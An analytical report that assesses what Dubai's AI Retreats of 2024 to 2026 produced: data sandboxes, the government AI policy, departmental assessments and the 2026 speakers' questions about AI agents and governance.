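Google and its partner, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, worked on a survey of small businesses that Google launched at a side session. The survey was a good idea because large suppliers and successful founders dominated the main programme, and small firms often lack the staff and data to use the same products as larger ones. It is unclear whether the school has published the results or whether any Dubai policy drew on them. Google sells AI to small businesses, so readers would need to see the questions as well as the answers to judge the results.

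Samsung and the United Nations Development Programme also held a closed award ceremony for a hackathon in which young people designed digital tools for climate action. It is similarly unclear what happened to the winning designs.

Sheikh Hamdan announced that the retreat would become annual, with the next one on 29 April 2025. The organisers held the second retreat eight days early, but did not keep to the annual schedule after that.

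### The roundtable proposals

**Access to government data** has moved forward the most. In September 2026, DFF, the Dubai Land Department and Digital Dubai invited companies to join a PropTech Data Sandbox, according to TradeArabia's *DFF opens new pathway for PropTech innovators through Sandbox Dubai* (2026). Al Bayan reported that the sandbox is meant to develop new uses for property data. Together with the health data call, it gives companies a possible route to valuable property and health records. A sandbox is a cautious way to share data because officials can choose the companies and set limits.

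It is still much narrower than the **data hub** that participants proposed. Whether Dubai has built such a hub since the retreat is unclear.

The **AI innovation centre** has no obvious successor either. DCAI runs an accelerator in which companies and departments build tools together. In December 2025 it presented the results of the second round, including assistants for call centre staff, a system for positioning ambulances and a tool for restoring archaeological artefacts, according to the Dubai Media Office. But the accelerator seems to be mainly for organisations, while participants in 2024 had wanted residents to help develop the tools.

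**AI in curricula** became federal policy in May 2025, when Sheikh Mohammed announced that government schools would teach AI as a subject from kindergarten to the final year. The roundtable had gone further, asking for AI in every subject. The decision also covers only a minority of Dubai's pupils, because most attend private schools.

Not all of this came from the retreat. The school policy came from the federal government, which had its own AI strategy. The infrastructure roundtable wanted Dubai to build more data centres, but building them was already part of DUB.AI in April 2024. When du announced a data centre worth AED 2 billion during Dubai AI Week, Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses announcement of AED2 billion hyperscale data centre* (2025) linked it to that plan. At most, the roundtables may have strengthened support for ideas that officials already liked.

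### Targets, progress reports and the case for speed

At the close of the first retreat, Sheikh Hamdan said the goal for the next phase was to "double the positive impact of AI". He gave no measure of that impact and no starting figure, so whether the goal was met cannot be checked. His order to speed up the ideas discussed that day cannot be checked for the same reason, and the organisers do not appear to have published a progress report on it.

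Later releases mostly report activity rather than results. For example, Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Seal Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* reports that 325 companies had applied by May 2025 for the Dubai AI Seal, a certificate for companies that sell or use AI. That number shows interest in the certificate, but readers would need to know how many companies failed, and why, to judge whether it makes AI more trustworthy. DCAI's list of accelerator projects would also be more useful if it showed how often the ambulance system cut response times or how often the complaint-handling agents made mistakes.

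It is unclear whether any independent body has assessed how Dubai's departments test and supervise their AI. The checks that officials publicise, such as the Cybersecurity Council's certificate for du, come from government bodies. The outside ranking that Al Olama cited in his keynote measured talent, not governance. A good independent assessment would examine particular systems, both those in use and those that departments abandoned.

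DFF's report sets out the organisers' argument for moving fast. The telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Lawmakers want evidence before they write rules, but much of the evidence appears only once people use a product. If regulators wait, the product may be too widespread to change, and investors may have gone elsewhere. DFF concludes that regulators should get involved early, through supervised trials.

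I think this is a good argument for small trials, where officials can limit the harm and stop if something goes wrong.

It is a much weaker case for quick adoption across government, because a department that gives all its users a new system at once has none of those protections.

Some of DFF's evidence is also poor. DFF claims that product information now reaches buyers 10 to 15 times faster than before the internet, but cites a study of true and false news online. It also claims that Generation Z adopts new platforms about 40% faster than millennials, but cites a paper on an online petition. It reports that 92% of firms completing the British financial sandbox went on to full authorisation, but the regulator chose those firms, and many might have succeeded without the sandbox.

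Sandbox Dubai could publish a report when projects leave its sandbox, and this would not delay trials. France's data protection authority already publishes such reports, which is part of the reason DFF cites it as a model.

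## The 2025 and 2026 retreats: smaller meetings within larger events

The second retreat, on 21 April 2025, was much smaller than the first, which had drawn somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 people the year before. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends launch of Dubai AI Week 2025* (2025), more than 150 government officials and experts met at the Museum of the Future. They came by invitation, and the four roundtables were closed to everyone else. The retreat was now one of ten main events in Dubai AI Week, which ran until 25 April.

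The organisers' page for the event, Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Retreat 2025*, had advertised a larger meeting, with over 1,000 decision makers and experts and workshops for the public. The same page called the meeting "invite-only". The Dubai AI Week website described a closed-door gathering of 100 or more, and by the day before the retreat the official figure was 150. Press staff had given the figure of 1,000 for the first retreat, so the organisers may have reused old text, or they may have planned a bigger event and changed their minds.

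The public side of the first retreat moved to another event, the Dubai Assembly for AI, which ran all week at AREA 2071, where companies had held their workshops in 2024. Dubai Media Office's preview, *Hamdan bin Mohammed*, lists 25 technology companies, 60 start-ups and more than 50 sessions there. Microsoft planned a session on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and Meta one on wearable devices. This division was sensible because officials could discuss policy in one place and watch product demonstrations in another. Industry leaders still took part in the closed discussions, but the organisers do not appear to have published a list of them.

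### The roundtables

The subjects barely changed from 2024 to 2025. The 2024 tables covered data regulation, computing infrastructure, funding and talent, while the 2025 tables covered data and governance, digital infrastructure, economy and investment, and talent development. The new titles are a little broader, since "governance" could include how a department supervises its AI as well as who may use its data. Returning to the same subjects was a good opportunity to check on the earlier proposals, such as the data hub, but the published accounts do not show whether anyone did.

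The organisers planned 12 "AI scenario discussions" across the four themes, presumably three for each table. Participants in such discussions usually work through an imagined situation, such as an AI system wrongly refusing thousands of benefit claims, and decide who would have to do what. This can expose gaps that a general conversation about governance would miss. The event page does not describe any of the scenarios, and the official accounts of the day do not mention them. According to the week's website, the retreat would also unveil ten AI initiatives, but the later accounts do not mention these either.

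Holding the retreat behind closed doors made it harder to follow. In 2024 DFF published a summary of each roundtable on the same day, and the organisers' one-year retrospective, the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *DCAI Impact Report* (2024), later included a chapter on the first retreat. For 2025, the Dubai Media Office covered all four roundtables in one sentence, saying that participants discussed policies and legislation, explored opportunities and outlined strategies.

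A reasonable argument for privacy is that a department head may admit to a failed project only in private. But Sheikh Hamdan attended all four discussions, so some officials may have been cautious anyway. The organisers could also have published the proposals without naming the speakers, as they did in 2024.

### Al Olama's case for acceleration

In his keynote, "The Next 5-10 Years - A Force Multiplier of a Nation's Potential", Al Olama argued that conversations about AI revolve around innovation and regulation, and that the UAE had added a third idea, acceleration. Mayyeri reported in *UAE Champions ‘AI Acceleration’ as Global Experts Convene at Dubai AI Retreat* that by this he meant "not just developing AI, but fast-tracking its use for real-world impact".

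He was right to separate inventing a technology from using it. A small country can gain a lot from systems that others built if its hospitals and offices use them. Acceleration is less clearly separate from regulation, because how fast a department should adopt a system depends on how well somebody has tested it, and testing is a large part of what regulators ask for. Mayyeri says the UAE wants to speed up without compromising on regulation, but the article has no example of a system that officials delayed or rejected.

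Al Olama also said that every "unicorn" (a start-up worth at least $1 billion) founded in the UAE had been "an AI-first company". That description does not easily fit Careem, which began as a ride-hailing app, or Kitopi, the restaurant business whose founder spoke at the first retreat, because customers pay them for rides and meals, though both companies may use AI heavily.

The preview also listed Michael Spranger, chief operating officer of Sony AI, and Yossi Matias, head of Google Research, as keynote speakers. Both may well have spoken, but the official accounts published afterwards do not mention them.

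### What came from the rest of the week

du had signed its cloud deal with Oracle at the first retreat itself. In 2025 the big announcements belonged to the wider week. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026* (2025) counts more than 30 new initiatives, partnerships and agreements. Neither that release nor the organisers' own summary, Dubai AI Week's *Outcomes of the Week* (2025), attributes any of them to the retreat. The main ones were:

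| Announcement | Who was responsible | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | du, with Microsoft | An investment of AED 2 billion, about $545 million |
| Dubai AI Seal | DCAI | The first certificates for trusted AI companies |
| AI policy for government entities | Digital Dubai and DFF | Common principles for all departments |
| AI Strategy 2030 | Roads and Transport Authority | 81 projects, meant to cut travel time by up to 30% |
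| Dubai AI Academy | Dubai AI Campus and the Dubai International Financial Centre | AI education for several sectors |
| PhD in AI | University of Birmingham Dubai | The first such programme in Dubai |

The AI policy "stems from commitments made during the AI Retreat 2024", according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025). If so, this is the clearest case of a retreat leading to a rule. The published accounts of the 2024 meeting contain no such commitment, although one panel discussed a framework for ethical and safe use.

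The policy asks for systems that people can understand, that put people first and that work with one another. One shared set of principles is better than a different set for each department. The policy's practical effect depends on enforcement, and the release does not identify a body to check compliance.

Three reports on AI in government also came out that week. One, by DCAI, described 15 of the 75 projects that Dubai had piloted. Another, the first *Dubai State of AI Report*, by Digital Dubai and DFF, examined more than 100 uses, some still in development.

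The third, a survey of employees about generative AI by Dubai's human resources department and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, was the most informative. In its statement on the week, the Dubai Media Office reported that 97% thought generative AI had a positive effect on government operations and 94% were optimistic about its effect on their workplace. Middle East AI News' *Senior managers in Dubai government use GenAI tools weekly* (2025) adds less favorable results from the same survey of more than 2,400 people: only 16% considered themselves advanced or expert users, and many departments lacked training and ethical guidance.

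The two sets of findings are compatible, since people can be enthusiastic about tools they hardly know. But the second set would have been much more useful to officials at the talent table.

### Assessing departments on their use of AI

The day before the retreat, Sheikh Hamdan promised in the Dubai Media Office preview that Dubai would "begin by assessing government entities based on their AI integration". He said it would also measure universities by their AI research and teaching, and that "those who do not embrace AI today will fall behind". In the version the organisers published after the week, the assessment would cover each entity's operations and the capabilities of its staff. Neither version includes a method, a deadline or the name of an assessor.

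There is no sign of published AI scores for Dubai's departments, though officials have done several related things.

The closest measure is the Dubai Government Digital Maturity Assessment for 2025. Dubai's culture authority came first in its customer experience index with 94%, 39 percentage points above the government average, according to Communicate's *Dubai Culture tops government digital experience rankings*. The average of about 55% suggests that the scoring is not especially generous. But the use of emerging technologies is only one of the index's 14 criteria, so a department could score well with a good website and little AI.

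The same article is one of the few to name a chief AI officer in a Dubai department, Mansoor Lootah. The culture authority estimated that AI, data analysis and better service design together saved it more than 13,000 working hours a year, but it did not say how much of that came from AI.

In October 2025 Sheikh Hamdan approved a Dubai AI Acceleration Taskforce to coordinate departments. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new AI initiatives to fast-track Dubai’s digital transformation* (2025) reports that DCAI had first consulted chief AI officers from 27 government entities, five more than in the original group, about the problems they faced. These talks could have served as an informal assessment, but the release includes no findings about individual departments.

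The federal government moved faster. In November 2025 Al Olama announced an index to assess how prepared federal entities are for AI, as Al Jundi's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index for Federal Entities launched* reported. The index does not fulfil the promise about Dubai's entities because it covers only federal ones.

In April 2026, Digital Dubai published a framework that sorts a department's AI systems into four groups, based on whether they serve staff or the public and whether they are agents that carry out tasks or systems that look up answers in an organisation's documents. According to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*, this should help departments set priorities and avoid building the same thing twice. The framework does not measure how well the systems work.

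Digital Dubai and DFF launched a second *State of AI Report* at the November 2026 retreat. It counted more than 90 AI applications in operation across 20 government entities, according to *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm (الإمارات اليوم). The article describes the report as a yearly evaluation of the emirate's overall progress.

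The official counts cannot be used to tell whether adoption grew, because officials probably count "systems", "applications" and "use cases" differently. The first report examined more than 100 uses, including unfinished ones. In April 2026 Digital Dubai said its framework had guided the deployment of more than 100 AI systems. Seven months later, the total for 20 entities was just over 90.

If Dubai does publish scores, it would be better to base them on whether services became faster or more accurate, and to give credit to departments that abandon failing systems. Scoring departments on how many AI systems they run would give them a reason to keep bad ones.

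### From April to November 2026

Sheikh Hamdan ended Dubai AI Week 2025 by ordering a second edition for April 2026 at twice the size, with 20 events. In February 2026 the organisers scheduled it for 6 to 9 April. Dubai Media Office's *Second edition of Dubai AI Week 2026 to take place* lists the retreat in the programme, along with meetings for chief AI officers from government and business. Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Week 2026 to convene government and tech leaders* gave exact dates for two of the larger conferences but listed the retreat's date as still to be confirmed.

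The retreat did not take place in April, and the organisers do not seem to have published a postponement notice. In July the Dubai AI Week website still described the 2026 event but gave no date. It also still had details of a competition planned for May 2024.

The National (2026) reported that organisers had postponed several other events in the region that year because of continuing Iranian attacks, including Arabian Travel Market, a trade fair in the UAE that moved from May to August. The article does not mention Dubai AI Week, and there seems to be no official explanation for its change of date.

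The week's events were then held on separate dates. The Dubai AI Festival, a business conference originally scheduled for 7 and 8 April, opened on 26 October. Sheikh Hamdan attended and approved a target of attracting more than 1,000 AI companies by 2030, according to Al Bayan. The retreat became part of Dubai Future Week, from 18 to 21 November.

Dubai Media Office's *Under Hamdan bin Mohammed’s directives, Dubai Future Week to be held* describes the new week as a combination of established events, including Dubai AI Week and DFF's Dubai Future Forum. The organisers expected more than 10,000 participants, while AI Week alone had drawn 30,000 in 2025, a third of them school students. Instead of doubling as planned, AI Week became part of a smaller event that also covered subjects such as housing, food, sport and space, though the festival in October made up for some of the difference.

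### The third retreat

The meeting on 18 November had two aims, according to Al Bayan. One was to document what Dubai had achieved with AI, and the organisers showed a short film about the previous two years. The other was to set new directions and decide which bodies would lead future projects. Naming lead bodies would have fixed a weakness of the 2024 proposals, none of which was assigned to a department, but the newspaper's report does not name any.

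Khalfan Belhoul, the chief executive of DFF, gave the opening talk, "From Access to Advantage". He argued that Dubai already had the infrastructure and the models, and asked where the advantage lay if every city could obtain the same technology. This was a better question than most at the first retreat, where speakers mainly discussed how to increase the use of AI.

As Pereira reported, Belhoul then asked who the customer is "once agents speak to agents". If a resident tells an AI agent to renew her car insurance and it negotiates with an insurer's agent, she may never see an advertisement or read the terms. The insurer has to get her agent to choose its policy, and a regulator has to decide who is responsible if the agent buys the wrong one. Consumer law is mostly written for cases where a person saw the offer and accepted it.

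He also asked whom people can trust when anyone can generate anything, and warned that AI would start to build and improve itself. This had already begun to some extent, since by November 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies.

The published accounts of the first retreat had not covered risks of this kind, so it was progress for the head of the organising body to raise one. But he drew a mostly practical lesson from it, that officials should get agents working efficiently and stay adaptable. He accepted that mistakes would happen and pointed to regulatory sandboxes as a way to test quickly while protecting people. Sandboxes, however, offer limited protection against a model that improves quickly after the trial, because regulators will have tested an earlier version.

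Younus Al Nasser, who runs the Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment, described three changes, the first of which concerned a woman who has just moved to Dubai and needs a visa, a bank account, a car and a phone line. She now has to approach each provider separately, but he said that in future she would ask once and the city would respond. Sheikh Hamdan's approval of the City AI Agent suggests that officials are serious about making this change.

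It would save newcomers a lot of trouble, but it is harder than it sounds. At least two of her four requests would go to private companies, and a bank has to check new customers itself. The agent would need to pass her personal details between all of them, so she would need a way to see what it had shared. One wrong entry could also delay all four requests at once.

In his second example, customers' agents negotiate prices and terms with other agents. Al Nasser said these agents "don't have preferences" and asked why one would choose Dubai over another city. That is only partly right, because an agent follows its user's instructions but also depends on its training and the information it can find, either of which can favour some sellers. Businesses will try to influence that information, much as they now try to appear first in a web search.

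The third example was personal. Work alerts and payment reminders distract him from his children, so he had handed tasks to an AI agent to spend more time with them. He admitted he could not answer some of his own questions.

A panel called "Beyond the Pilot Stage" covered topics closer to the departments' daily work. Its members were Aisha Miran of the education regulator, which had been missing from the first list of chief AI officers, and Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, the head of the Dubai Health Authority. Al Bayan reports that they discussed education, health, energy and water, as well as what the public expects and which solutions had proved effective, but it does not describe any of those solutions.

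The subject was well chosen, because many organisations in the country get stuck between pilots and daily use. In a pilot, a keen team watches the system closely and can correct its errors by hand, whereas in daily use the system has to work with old databases, staff who did not volunteer, and far more unusual cases. *UAE leads global Chief AI Officer adoption*, from Middle East AI News, reports a study by IBM and DFF in which 76% of UAE organisations were still at the pilot stage with limited deployment, against 60% worldwide.

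The federal government also set a demanding example for Dubai's departments. It planned to use agentic AI to transform half of its sectors and services within two years, as Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) reported in May.

Officials took the speakers' questions home to discuss with their teams. The questions are good ones for a department to work on, but they are broad. For example, "who is the customer?" would mean something different to a hospital than to a customs office. The published accounts do not show that anyone divided them up.

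Neither newspaper reported any speakers from AI companies, although Pereira wrote that industry leaders attended. AI companies had spoken three weeks earlier at the AI Festival. Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, reported on a panel there with Peng Xiao, the chief executive of the Emirati AI group G42. At the 2024 retreat, all six speakers on the two main panels came from business.
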